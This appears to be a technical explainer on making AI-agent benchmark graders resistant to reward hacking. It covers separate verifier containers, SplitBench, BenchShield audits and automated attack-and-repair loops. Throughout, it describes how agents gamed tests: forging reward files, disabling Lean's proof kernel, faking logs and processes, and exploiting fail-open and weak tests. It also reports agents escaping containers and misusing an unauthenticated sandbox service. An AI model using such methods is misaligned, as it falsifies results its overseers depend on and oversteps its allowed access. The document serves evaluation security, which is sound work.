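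Even in a fresh environment, the verifier may rely on a report from a test program that shares a process with the agent's code. To keep the answers outside the environment, the environment must instead return the values that the submission produced, and a trusted program elsewhere must decide whether they are right.

### How much isolation removes

Zheng and colleagues tested several of these measures against cheating that had already happened. Their system, BenchShield, divides the soundness of a score into seven dimensions:

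| Dimension | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Observation | The agent cannot see protected material, such as hidden answers |
| Authority | The agent cannot control anything that belongs to the grading |
| Handoff | Nothing from the agent enters the grading except the declared outputs |
| Reward provenance | The recorded score comes from the trusted grading process |
| Failure handling | Crashes, timeouts, malformed outputs and skipped tests do not pass |
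| Release and reset | Logs, feedback and leftover files do not leak secrets or affect later runs |
| Semantic adequacy | The evidence that the grader accepts means what the task's designers intended |

A run can satisfy some of these conditions and fail others. In the Lean example, the agent's proof file switched off part of the proof checker. This meant the run failed the authority and handoff conditions, but it satisfied reward provenance because the score still came from the trusted grading process.

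They considered six measures one at a time against the 419 cheating episodes in their collection, which came from 178 task packages. For each episode, they asked whether the measure would have made the agent's route impossible. They counted a measure as closing a package on a given dimension only if it would have blocked every episode in that package that involved that dimension.

| Measure, used alone | Exposed packages that it closed |
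|---|---|
| Separate verifier environment | 82–95% on observation, authority, handoff and reward provenance |
| Hiding verifier files until grading | Most of what the separate verifier achieved on observation |
| Restricted user account for the agent | About half on observation and authority |
| Read-only task files | A third on authority |
| Limits on system calls and special privileges | 2% |
| No network access | 2% |

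Read-only files did not stop agents from altering installed packages, placing fake programs where the system would find them first, or changing data through a running service. Only the separate verifier closed any packages on handoff or reward provenance. No measure helped with semantic adequacy or failure handling.

The figures come from past episodes, and Zheng and colleagues did not rerun the agents with the measures in place. An agent that finds one route blocked may look for another. The 2% figure for network access is especially likely to mislead, because agents in this collection mostly had easier routes inside the container. Once those are closed, agents may use the network more, as they did to reach Hugging Face's systems in July.

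Zeng and colleagues tested new attacks after separating the verifiers of 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate with hints from published exploits fell from 88.2% to 3.9%, but the model still succeeded in 89.9% of attempts when it could read the verifier's code. The pattern was the same on KernelBench.

Zheng and colleagues also built a formal model of grading, from setting up the task to releasing the score, and used a program to check every state the model could reach. In the model, a separate verifier completely protects observation, handoff and reward provenance. Measured protection is lower because the model leaves out some details. For example, it treats a declared file as a single object, although the file can contain code that runs during grading. It also treats a task's mailbox as public, although an agent might find protected information there.

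### How SplitBench judges a program it cannot trust

SplitBench, which Houlamy and colleagues published in November 2026, keeps both the answers and the verdict away from the agent's code. They explain it with a DeepSWE task in which the agent must add Python-style slicing with a step to ABS, a small scripting language. `"abcdef"[::2]` should return every second character, "ace", and `"abcdef"[::-1]` should return the text backwards, "fedcba".

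In the original benchmark, one test file holds the expressions, the expected values and the code that compares them, and it runs in an environment that the agent's code can control. SplitBench divides the work as follows:

1. **Work.** The agent edits the ABS interpreter, the program that runs ABS code, in its own environment. It can try any expressions it likes, but the results don't count towards its score.
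2. **Capture.** After that environment stops, SplitBench collects the files the agent changed in the interpreter's folder. It leaves out test files, compiled files and anything outside the folder.
3. **Rebuild.** SplitBench copies the changes onto a fresh copy of the original environment and builds the interpreter there.
4. **Challenge.** A small program called an adapter receives a list of expressions, including `"abcdef"[::2]`, but no expected values. The environment has no network connection.
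5. **Observation.** The adapter runs each expression in the agent's interpreter and returns whatever comes out, such as the text "ace" or an error message.
6. **Validation.** SplitBench checks that the reply has the right format and is not too large.
7. **Judgement.** A trusted program called the Oracle, which runs outside the environment, compares each value with the expected one and decides the verdict.

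The full conversion covers the original 12 tests and their 109 inputs.

Suppose the agent's code takes over the whole environment in step 5, including the adapter. It can return any text, but "all tests passed" is useless because the Oracle only accepts values. The attempt passes only if every returned value equals the corresponding expected value. The agent has not seen the expected values, and it first sees the challenge when grading begins. If the tests are good and the answers aren't public, the practical way to return the right values is to compute them.

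Houlamy and colleagues assume that the agent may have read all of the grading code, including the adapter and the Oracle, so their design requires only the hidden data and a random seed to stay secret. The operator chooses the seed for each run. Where the original test generates random inputs, the seed prevents the agent from predicting them.

SplitBench also addresses two weaknesses that a separate container doesn't fix. It counts a crash, timeout or malformed reply as a failure, so an agent can't pass by preventing evidence from appearing. It also runs each test, or group of tests that the original benchmark ran together, in a fresh environment. In the `polyglot-c-py` task, this stops the Python side from replacing the compiled C program before that program is tested.

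Some tasks can be graded without running the agent's code. In `chess-best-move`, for example, the agent looks at a picture of a chessboard and writes the winning moves to a file. SplitBench reads the file, up to a size limit, and compares the moves with the expected ones.

The replies themselves can be dangerous. During development, a reviewing model found an Oracle that used a number supplied by the submission to decide how much memory to reserve. A submission could have reported a huge number and exhausted the grading machine's memory, so Houlamy and colleagues limited the memory of every Oracle.

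### Converting existing benchmarks

Rewriting a whole benchmark's grading by hand would be slow, so Houlamy and colleagues used two agents, both running Claude Opus 5.5. One agent converted a task and the other reviewed the conversion for faults. They repeated this until the reviewer approved it.

Each conversion then had to pass four kinds of test. The benchmark's own solution had to pass both the old and the new grader, and an empty attempt had to fail both. Both graders had to give the same result for each plausible but wrong solution. SplitBench also had to reject every attack that the converting agent had written for the task.

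| | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 89 | 113 |
| Converted | 68 | 112 |
| Excluded because the design does not support them | 14 | 0 |
| Excluded for other reasons | 7 | 1 |

Of the 202 tasks, 180 converted. The 14 unsupported tasks included the four with speed targets, others that needed special privileges, and some whose deliverable was a running service. SplitBench is therefore best suited to tasks that end in a set of files, as almost all DeepSWE tasks do.

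The median conversion cost about $10 in model use and took just under two hours. All 180 conversions cost about $3,000 in total, an average of nearly $17 each, because some were much more expensive. These figures exclude the agents that coordinated the work and the later changes made when Houlamy and colleagues revised their rules. Even so, most organisations that run large evaluations could afford it.

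A single pass by a capable model would have left many of the new graders flawed. The reviewing agent found something to correct in 173 of the 180 conversions, including at least one security problem in 67 of them.

Houlamy and colleagues tested whether the new graders gave the same results as the old ones on ordinary work. They had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT 6.1 Sol attempt the tasks, then graded the same files with both the old and new graders. The results agreed in 98.7% of 1,374 comparisons, and none of the 18 disagreements came from an error in SplitBench or in a conversion.

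The 98.7% agreement leaves out seven attempts on two tasks where SplitBench rejected the agent's files because they contained symbolic links (files that point to other files). The rejections were a fault in the conversions. If those attempts counted as disagreements, agreement would be 98.2%.

Agents also solved about as many tasks with SplitBench as without it. Over two runs, Sonnet passed 243 attempts with SplitBench and 241 without it, while GPT passed 274 with it and 284 without. Chance could explain some of GPT's small drop, and so could SplitBench's stricter environment, which turns off web search and doesn't keep software that the agent installed outside the task's folder.

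The rule about test reports has one important exception. Most DeepSWE tasks include regression tests, which check that a change has not broken existing features, and there can be thousands of them. In 87 of the 112 converted DeepSWE tasks, SplitBench accepts the test program's own report on these tests. An agent could therefore break an existing feature and hide the damage, but to pass, it would still need the right values for the new feature.

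### What common frameworks do

Most evaluation frameworks isolate the agent from the operator's computer, but they differ in how well they isolate grading from the agent. This table draws mainly on the comparison by Houlamy and colleagues.

| Framework | Where submitted code runs during grading | What separates it from the grading | What the agent can still affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Usually the sandbox where the agent worked | The scoring code runs outside the sandbox | The tools, files and processes that the tests use |
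| METR's Task Standard | The agent's container | Different user accounts | Measurements taken inside that container |
| Harbor, shared | The agent's container | User accounts, if the task's author sets them | Tools, test reports and often the reward file |
| Harbor, separate | A new container | Only declared outputs cross over | Tests that run beside the submitted code |
| SWE-bench harness | A new container | Only the patch crosses over | The test log that determines the verdict |
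| Harbor with the Rewardkit Worker | The verifier's container, under a restricted account | File permissions | Other test cases in the same container, unless the author separates them |
| SplitBench | A new container for each test or group of tests | The answers and the verdict stay outside | The values returned to the Oracle |

Harbor's separate verifier is the easiest improvement for many existing tasks. When Harbor introduced it in May 2026, task authors had to opt in by setting the verifier's mode to "separate" and listing the files to copy. They can also turn off the verifier container's internet access or use a separate verifier for each step of a longer task.

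Grading in a separate container has a practical drawback, because only files are carried over. A web server the agent left running will not be there when grading starts, and the task instructions must specify where to save everything the verifier needs. Otherwise, honest agents will fail because part of their work stayed in the old container.

Harbor describes Rewardkit as a package that checks the agent's work against a set of criteria and writes the reward file. The Rewardkit Worker, proposed in October 2026, lets those checks run submitted code under a restricted account inside the verifier's container, so the code doesn't get the verifier's permissions.

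This is safer than loading the agent's code into the test program, but less safe than SplitBench. The expected answers are still in the container that runs the submission, protected only by file permissions and the operating system. Each task's author must also choose to use the Worker and decide which results to rely on. If the author accepts the submitted program's exit code, a program can still do nothing and report success.

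A stronger sandbox would not make up for these differences. Some operators run agents in small virtual machines, which are harder to escape than ordinary containers. But the `conftest.py` hook and o3's search for the scorer's answer both stay inside their containers. They would still work if the same setup ran in a virtual machine because, as Houlamy and colleagues point out, they use only access that the benchmark allows.

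### When the grader has to enter the agent's container

Some graders need more than a few copied files. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 60 software tasks that tests engineering judgement as well as working code. For example, an agent may need to notice that a harmless-looking change would replace part of a live system. A language model grades the agent's work against a list of criteria that experts wrote. It reads the record of that work, runs the code and sometimes opens the finished application in a browser.

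This grader works in the agent's own container, so Heiner and colleagues added several safeguards:

- The criteria enter the container only after the agent's turn has ended.
- The system takes the grade from the grader's own output, not from a file that the agent could change, and compares the grading program with its official release.
- It stops any processes the agent left running, both before and after the model grades the work.
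- The grader ignores instruction files that the agent left in the workspace, which could otherwise tell the model how to grade.
- The step that collects the agent's changes does not rely on the project's own settings for Git, the tool that tracks changes to code, since the agent could use them to hide an edit.
- For each attempt, the system records signs of tampering, such as altered system packages or a reward file that existed before grading.

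In 44 of the 60 tasks, the system also runs automatic checks, usually the project's own tests. The grader sees their output next to the agent's changes, so it can notice if the agent rewrote the tests to make them pass. The output never sets the score directly.

Taking the grade from the grader's output is a useful safeguard for any system that can't move its verifier out of the agent's reach. It would have stopped an agent from forging a FrontierSWE score by creating the reward file in advance. But if the agent has replaced a program that the grader uses to inspect the work, the grader's output may itself be wrong.

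The tamper records help with this, but mostly against kinds of tampering that someone thought to list. Heiner and colleagues did not test their safeguards on agents told to cheat, so it is hard to say how well they work. A separate environment is safer for tasks that can end in a set of files. If the verifier has to inspect a running system, safeguards like these are much better than nothing.

### Redesigning the spam classifier check

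The spam classifier task from the first worked example produces a set of files, so its check is fairly easy to repair. Having the agent submit `predictions.csv` instead of an accuracy score solved the forgery problem, as long as the true labels were out of the agent's reach.

But a file of predictions is a weak deliverable when the task is to train a classifier. The agent is a language model and could read the 1,000 messages and label them itself. The labels might be correct, but there would be no classifier. A better check runs the classifier on messages that the agent has never seen:

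1. The instructions ask for a folder called `submission`, containing the classifier and a program that reads messages and returns a label for each one. They also list the software that will be available during grading.
2. When the agent stops, the evaluation system copies only that folder into a fresh container without network access.
3. It sends in 1,000 new messages without their labels.
4. It accepts a reply only if it contains exactly 1,000 labels, each either "spam" or "not spam", and arrives within a time limit. Any other result is a failure.
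5. A program outside the container compares the reply with the true labels, calculates the accuracy and records a pass if at least 900 are correct.

The earlier methods of cheating then no longer help:

| Attempt to cheat | Result |
|---|---|
| Overwrite `results.json` | No effect, because nothing reads the file |
| Make `evaluate.py` skip difficult messages | No effect, because the verifier has its own scoring code |
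| Replace `python3` in the working container | No effect, because the fresh container has its own copy |
| Submit code that prints "accuracy 0.94" | Failure, because the reply is not a list of labels |
| Submit code that crashes | Failure, because a missing reply never passes |

The weaker classifier, which labelled 840 of 1,000 messages correctly, would probably score about 0.84 again and fail. To pass, the agent has to improve the classifier or get the labels from somewhere else.

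The instructions need to be precise to be fair to honest agents. A good classifier will fail if the agent trained it with a library that the fresh container lacks. The designer should therefore test the whole process with a known good classifier before grading any agents.

The agent also shouldn't receive detailed feedback on the hidden messages between attempts. If it sees its exact accuracy after each submission, it can change its answer for one message at a time and work out the labels. If the accuracy rises from 0.840 to 0.841, the new label is correct, and if it falls, the old one was. About 1,000 submissions would reveal every label without the agent opening the file that contains them.

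Feedback on running time and memory use can leak information too. Mareš estimates that a program could use these reported figures to encode about 13 bits of information on each hidden test. For the spam classifier, the simplest precaution is to grade once, after the agent has finished, and send the result only to the operator. If the agent needs feedback while it works, the designer can give it a separate set of labelled messages for practice.

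## What can still go wrong when the grader is separate?

A separate verifier keeps the agent away from the tests, the answers and the score, but it still has to open or run whatever the agent submits. In the notation V(d, m(d)), the agent no longer supplies the measurement m(d), but it still chooses the deliverable d. That deliverable can interfere with the measurement from inside, crash it in a way that counts as a pass, or satisfy a weak test without doing the task.

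### A proof that switched off its own checker

In the Lean proof from Terminal-Bench 3 described earlier, the attack was in the deliverable itself. Zheng and colleagues report that the agent's patch set the option `debug.skipKernelTC` in the project's source code, which skipped the kernel, and then supplied a term of the wrong type that the kernel would have rejected.

The agent had also tried to edit the build cache, which stores previously compiled files. That edit never entered the patch, so it didn't affect the result. The verifier's boundary excluded the cache because it wasn't part of the deliverable, but it couldn't block a setting inside the deliverable.

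Rejecting any patch that mentions the option would be another blocklist. In a similar Terminal-Bench 2.0 task, `prove-plus-comm`, Houlamy and colleagues saw one attack disable a soundness check and another redefine the plus sign so that the theorem became trivial. Banning one option would not catch the second attack.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones, and recommends a tool called comparator for them. Someone first writes the theorem statement in a trusted environment. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox and exports it as data. Outside the sandbox, it replays the proof through Lean's kernel, an independent checker or both, and checks that the proved statement matches the trusted one. An option set in the agent's source can't affect a kernel that runs elsewhere, and if the agent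 redefined the plus sign, the proved statement would no longer match.

Even this check depends on the kernel being correct. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) announced a fix for a kernel bug that let a malicious program prove any statement, including a false one, even with comparator. The independent checker nanoda did not have this bug. But Ramana Kumar, who discovered the kernel bug, showed that a single proof could exploit both it and an unrelated bug in nanoda that its developers had recently fixed. Using two checkers still makes an attack harder, because the attacker needs a flaw in each.

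### Files that run when the verifier opens them

A verifier can accidentally run the agent's code. Python's pickle format, which people often use to save trained models, stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call almost any function. Loading a pickled file can therefore run code before the verifier uses the model.

Suppose the verifier for the spam classifier task loaded a pickled classifier into its own process and calculated the accuracy there. Loading the file could run code that replaces the accuracy function with one that always returns 0.94. The result would then be false even though the verifier had its own labels and scoring code.

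Pickle is the example that Zheng and colleagues give for the deliverables, mentioned earlier, that could run code when the verifier loaded them.

A safer format stores only numbers, and trusted code rebuilds the model from them. If the task allows any kind of classifier, the verifier can load it in a container that holds no labels and export only the predictions, as in the redesigned check. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents keep building on their own code, takes similar precautions with programs. Its verifiers rebuild each program from source and ignore any compiled file in the workspace. They run the program under an account that can't read the expected outputs or write the reward file, and they stop the agent's processes before computing the reward.

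A loaded model can also cheat without tampering with anything. In Terminal-Bench's `pytorch-model-recovery` task, an attacking agent submitted a model that returned the target values the test had given it, so its measured error was zero.

### Missing results that still pass

A fail-open test, which passes when evidence is missing, still does so after it is moved to another container. Terminal-Bench's `mcmc-sampling-stan` task asks for statistical estimates, but its test checks their values only if the result files exist. One attack on the converted task replaced the sampling library with a stub, left no result files, and passed.

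The `filter-js-from-html` task has a less obvious version of this flaw. The agent must write a filter that removes scripts from web pages, but the test checks for remaining scripts only when the filter exits successfully. An attacking agent passed with a filter that removed no scripts. The filter rejected every page containing a script and returned harmless pages unchanged.

The fix is to require a result for every case before checking any of them. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes a strict evaluator that does this for short Python programs. If a submission exits early, it produces no valid return value and fails. The evaluator compares outputs as plain text, so a submission can't pass by returning an object that compares equal to everything. It also never loads `conftest.py`.

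Blaming the agent for every failure could be unfair if the container system itself breaks. Houlamy and colleagues mark such attempts invalid and count them as neither passes nor failures. They still count a crash inside the environment that runs the agent's code as a failure, since the code may have caused it.

### Tests that ask too little

In Terminal-Bench's `count-dataset-tokens`, the agent must count the tokens in a dataset and write the number to a file. The test checks only that the right number appears somewhere in the file. One attacking agent passed by writing every number below ten million, which takes about 79 megabytes with one separator per number.

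Isolating the grader further would not help, because the test checks the file the agent was asked to produce and finds the right number in it. The test should instead require the file to contain one whole number and nothing else.

Other tests also checked only one consequence of a correct solution. The `adaptive-rejection-sampler` task requires a program that draws random numbers from any suitable distribution the user specifies. Its test checked the statistics of a single run with the standard normal distribution, so a program that always drew from that distribution passed. In two image tasks, a one-pixel picture passed a similarity check meant for a complete picture.

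An agent can get an undeserved pass without trying to cheat. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that wrote all seven requested tests but put them in a new file instead of the existing one named in the requirements. The benchmark passed it anyway, and the paper treats this as a verifier weakness, not reward hacking.

Test authors can find some of these weaknesses by submitting work that should fail. *Multi-step SWE* tests each new requirement with cases that the code from the previous step fails, so an agent gets no credit for leaving the code unchanged. The designers also tested their verifiers against fake solutions during development.

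### Attacking and repairing in turns

Zeng and colleagues automated this kind of testing. They gave both the attacking and the repairing to GPT-5.6-Luna, a weaker model than the ones they later used to test the result. The procedure for each task was as follows:

1. **Separate.** The system runs the task's reference solution in a disposable container and notes which files change. These files become the initial list of outputs that will cross to a fresh verifier container. The list starts out broad and usually includes the whole working folder.
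2. **Attack.** A model called the hacker reads the verifier's code and the output list, and gets three attempts to pass without doing the task. A judge model decides whether a passing attempt really cheated.
3. **Repair.** A model called the fixer sees the attack and changes the verifier, the agent's environment or the output list.
4. **Validate.** A reviewer model rejects repairs that weaken the checks or change the task. Every known good solution that can be replayed must still pass. A new agent must then solve the task from the original instructions alone, without seeing the verifier.
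5. **Repeat.** If the repair passes, the hacker attacks the new version. If it fails, the fixer tries again with the reasons for the rejection.

The procedure ends after 15 rounds, or earlier if the hacker can't find another exploit. The recorded model use cost about $1.45 per Terminal-Bench task, not counting some of the judging and reviewing.

The researchers then tested three stronger models on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. Each model had three attempts per task to solve it honestly and three to cheat under each set of conditions. The table shows the share of Claude Opus 5's attempts that succeeded.

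| State of the verifier | Honest attempts | Attacks, no extra information | Attacks, with published exploits as hints | Attacks, with the verifier's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Separated | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| After 2 rounds of repair | 92.8% | 18.3% | 10.5% | 76.8% |
| After all repairs | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

Separating the grader cut uninformed attacks by more than half, but hardly affected attackers who could read the verifier. The hints help explain this, because all eight described ways to take over the container where grading would happen, such as replacing `bash` or leaving a background process to rewrite the test script. None of these methods works if grading happens in a fresh container. After separation, hints even seemed to hurt the attacker, perhaps because it spent its attempts on methods that no longer worked.

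An attacker with the verifier's code doesn't need to control the container. It can see what the tests check and submit something that meets those conditions, or see which functions the tests call and write a deliverable that interferes with them. Both attacks use the declared outputs, so only better tests or a narrower output list can prevent them.

As on KernelBench, the figure for informed attackers (63.1%) is the safer guide if the verifier is public. The result looks worse when counted by task, since Opus 5 with the verifier's code could still cheat at least once in three attempts on 71.6% of the tasks after all the repairs.

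The repairs were less effective on SETA, the automatically generated collection. On 155 of its tasks, Opus 5's success rate with the verifier's code fell from 98.9% to 74.2%, and its uninformed rate fell from 90.1% to 35.1%. The repairs also interfered more with honest work on SETA. Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest success rate fell from 92.5% to 84.5%, although it had barely changed on Terminal-Bench.

### Successive repairs on the Astropy task

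The Astropy task shows why one repair is rarely enough. The first two attacks, described earlier, altered the test files and then disabled the NumPy comparison function that the tests used. The next steps were:

- The fixer wrote a comparison function that did not depend on NumPy. The hacker's code examined the functions that were calling it, found the new comparison function and overwrote it.
- The fixer wrote the comparisons directly into the tests, so that there was no longer a separate function to replace.
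- The hacker then tried fabricating answers for the test cases, skipping tests and ending the program early. The fixer made the verifier check the answers independently and confirm that every test had finished.

Opus 5, with the verifier's code, failed in all three of its attempts on the final version.

For comparison, Zeng and colleagues collected up to 15 successful attacks on each separated verifier and gave them all to the fixer for a single repair. On Astropy, that repair kept the NumPy function, and Opus 5 succeeded in all three attempts. The original attacks had easier routes, so presumably none of them had shown how important the function was.

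Across the 102 tasks, informed attacks still succeeded in 83.3% of attempts after a single validated repair and 63.1% after repeated ones. The repeated procedure cost about six times as much, so some of its advantage may come from the extra computing. More than half of the improvement since the grader was separated came in the first two rounds, and the last five rounds lowered the rate by only about 4 percentage points.

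### Which parts of the procedure matter

Removing one part at a time showed what each contributed. The table again gives Opus 5's success rate per attempt, after all the repairs.

| Version of the procedure | Honest attempts | Uninformed attacks | Attacks with the verifier's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |
| The hacker can't read the verifier | 93.8% | 25.8% | 91.2% |
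| The fixer can't change the output list | 93.8% | 24.2% | 86.6% |
| No separation | 91.2% | 33.3% | 92.8% |
| No validation of repairs | 71.2% | 7.5% | 57.5% |

Letting the weaker hacker read the verifier made a large difference, because without that access it missed many of the routes that a stronger, informed attacker later found. Repairs alone did not make up for a shared container. After all the repairs, attacks that used the published hints still succeeded 82.0% of the time without separation, compared with 5.2% under the complete procedure.

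The version without validation had the lowest attack rates, but only because many of its verifiers also rejected honest work. A verifier that rejects everything would have an attack rate of zero. Most of the damage appeared early, and the honest success rate had already fallen to 74.8% after two rounds.

No single validation step explains the 20-point gap in honest success. Replaying known solutions was the only step whose removal lowered the honest rate, and only by 3.6 points, so the steps probably catch many of the same bad repairs. The fresh agent is still useful for catching repairs that break solutions nobody has recorded. On the task `pytorch-model-cli`, one repair passed all 11 replays but no longer copied a file that a new, legitimate solution needed. The fresh agent's attempt failed, and the fixer restored the file.

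These 102 tasks were ones that GPT-5.6-Luna could both solve and cheat on, so the figures don't measure how vulnerable Terminal-Bench is as a whole. The procedure also labels a task "robust" when Luna runs out of successful attacks, but a stronger model might still find one.

### Attacks on SplitBench

Houlamy and colleagues ran a similar test on SplitBench, which keeps the expected answers and the verdict outside the environment that runs the agent's code. They told Claude Opus 5.5 to pass each of the 180 converted tasks without solving it. The model had one attempt per task with only a description of SplitBench's design, and another with the task's grading code as well. It never received the hidden data.

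They also forbade it from escaping its container, attacking the host machine or the network components, sending data to outside services, or gaining extra privileges. They added these restrictions because the model's safeguards otherwise stopped the attacks. The safeguards still stopped 53 of the 360 attempts, and 64 of the remaining 307 passed.

| Why the attempt passed | Design description only | With the grading code |
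|---|---|---|
| Weak tests in the original task | 14 | 33 |
| Answers that were already public | 7 | 5 |
| Faked implementation | 0 | 3 |
| Error in converting the task | 1 | 1 |
| Flaw in SplitBench itself | 0 | 0 |
| **Total passes** | **22 of 139** | **42 of 168** |

If each attempt had the same independent chance of finding a flaw in SplitBench, finding none in 307 attempts would put that chance below about 1%, with 95% confidence. This limit applies only to one attacker working under these restrictions. An agent in a real evaluation might try the forbidden methods, and agents in OpenAI's July incident used a flaw in the Linux kernel to escape a container.

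The 47 passes through weak tests came from 34 tasks: 29 of the 68 converted Terminal-Bench tasks (43%) and 5 of the 112 from DeepSWE (4%). Conversion doesn't change a task's tests, so even a secure grader can't be better than those tests.

A careful reader could have seen both conversion errors. In one, a comment in the grading code for `chess-best-move` contained the answer. In the other, the converted grader for a package server setup task never tested the server the agent had set up.

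The faked implementations show a limit of hiding the answers. In one DeepSWE task, the agent had to add a networking feature. Its code sent the grader a correctly formatted reply without running the tests. The expected results, such as an error or a blocked call, could be worked out from the task and the grading code. Hiding the answers protects a test only if they are hard to guess. For example, a file of coin flips fails on 1,000 spam labels but would have a good chance on two.

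One of the other two fakes handed the work to an existing library, and the other replaced the function that called the submitted code. The original graders rejected all three fakes, but only because the agent had written its attacks for SplitBench. Houlamy and colleagues point out that the original graders would be easier to attack in the same way, since the agent's code could report a pass without producing any correct values.

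### Tasks that resist separation

Fourteen Terminal-Bench tasks did not fit SplitBench's design:

| What the task needs | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Special privileges or changes to system folders | 5 |
| A speed target | 4 |
| A running process as the deliverable | 3 |
| A deliverable outside any folder the grader can reasonably copy | 2 |

When grading moves to a new container, as it does with Harbor's separate verifier, any running service is lost. For new tasks, a designer can often avoid this by asking the agent for the program and a start-up script, so that the verifier can start the service itself. That doesn't work if the task is to repair a live system without interrupting it.

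The verifier should also contact the service with its own tools. In the `kv-store-grpc` task, the agent must build a server that stores data, but the test reaches the server through a client library loaded from the agent's files. An attacking agent wrote a client library that answered every request itself, without a server.

Sometimes the verifier can observe what a program does instead of relying on the program's own report. In SETA's task 1301, the agent must repair a program that manages worker processes. The program must tell its workers to stop, wait, and then forcibly stop any still running. Zeng and colleagues report that the test originally read log messages, which the hacker faked. The fixer then made the verifier watch the processes directly. In response, the hacker rewrote the worker that was supposed to ignore the stop request so that it obeyed, and later launched fake processes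 under the expected names. Finally, the verifier ran the program under a restricted account that couldn't change the worker scripts, and Opus 5's informed attacks fell from three successes in three attempts to none.

Requirements about how the agent does the work are harder to check, because two different methods can leave identical outputs. In Terminal-Bench's `cobol-modernization` task, the agent must rewrite an old COBOL program in Python. One attacking agent submitted a Python program that compiled and ran the original COBOL. Leaving the COBOL compiler out of the test environment could prevent this. But no similar fix would distinguish the two runs on telecom records described earlier, where the agent worked out the groupings in one run and downloaded the labels in the other.

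### Records that the agent cannot change

If the output doesn't show how the agent worked, the evaluator needs a record of the run, and it matters who writes that record. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* requires a transcript of the agent's steps for every passing attempt and gives reward hacking a score of zero. This is a reasonable minimum, but the agent writes part of the transcript, which may also leave out what happened during grading.

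BenchShield, by Zheng and colleagues, uses the software that runs the evaluation to record the operations requested in the container, the files passed into grading, the verifier's inputs and the source of the score. Fixed rules check this record for forbidden steps. Language-model auditors handle questions the rules can't settle, such as whether a downloaded file contained the answers. Each auditor sees only the evidence for its own question, and none can change the record.

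BenchShield gives each run one of four results: the run passed the checks, the task had a weakness but no evidence shows the agent used it, the agent attempted or used a forbidden route, or the evidence is inconclusive. The researchers tested it on 144 runs of 60 tasks where the task's files alone couldn't show whether the agent was responsible.

| Kind of run | Runs | Right | Wrong | Inconclusive |
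|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, with no exposed weakness | 34 | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, on a task with a weakness | 50 | 37 | 3 | 10 |
| Cheating | 60 | 50 | 2 | 8 |
| **Total** | **144** | **121** | **5** | **18** |

The 96% accuracy means that 121 of the 126 verdicts were correct. Counting the 18 inconclusive runs as mistakes would lower it to 84%. None of the cheating runs passed the checks, although BenchShield attributed two of them to a weakness that the agent had not used. The test was also somewhat artificial. The honest runs in the first row executed the task's reference solution, the other honest agents had guidance on how to solve the task, and the cheating runs were replays of recorded ones.

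The language model that judged without such records was 36% accurate. By majority vote over three trials, it missed 65% of the cheating runs and wrongly accused 62.5% of the honest ones. Guessing would have done better, so the transcripts in this sample must have been unusually misleading for the model. The sample also consisted of 40 separately chosen runs. The gap between 96% and 36% therefore exaggerates the value of better records, especially since Bercovich and colleagues' monitor used only commands and their results and did much better on other runs.

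False accusations would matter more if cheating were rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs involve cheating and every task has a weakness. At the rates in the table, BenchShield would flag about 8 of the cheating runs and 59 of the 990 honest ones, so only about one flag in eight would be correct. A flag should therefore prompt a person to review the run, and shouldn't change the score automatically. Houlamy and colleagues recommend the same for any monitor that reads transcripts, because an agent could write its transcript to mislead the monitor.

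Heiner and colleagues have the verifier record whether the project's starting commit is dated after the container started, which could mean that the agent replaced the original history.

BenchShield infers what the agent did inside the container from the agent's tool calls, so it could miss a program that opened its own low-level network connection. Checking the fixed rules takes less than two minutes and needs no language model, but a full audit costs $5 to $10 per run.

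Records of runs can also reveal weaknesses that no one could find by reading the task. In a SkillsBench task based on the game Civilization VI, the agent had no permission to write to the folder the verifier would grade. It found that the service managing its container accepted requests from inside the container without a password, and used the service to put a file in the folder. The verifier rejected the file, and the run scored zero. But the service belonged to the sandbox provider and appeared in none of the task's files, so every other benchmark using the same sandbox configuration had the same weakness.
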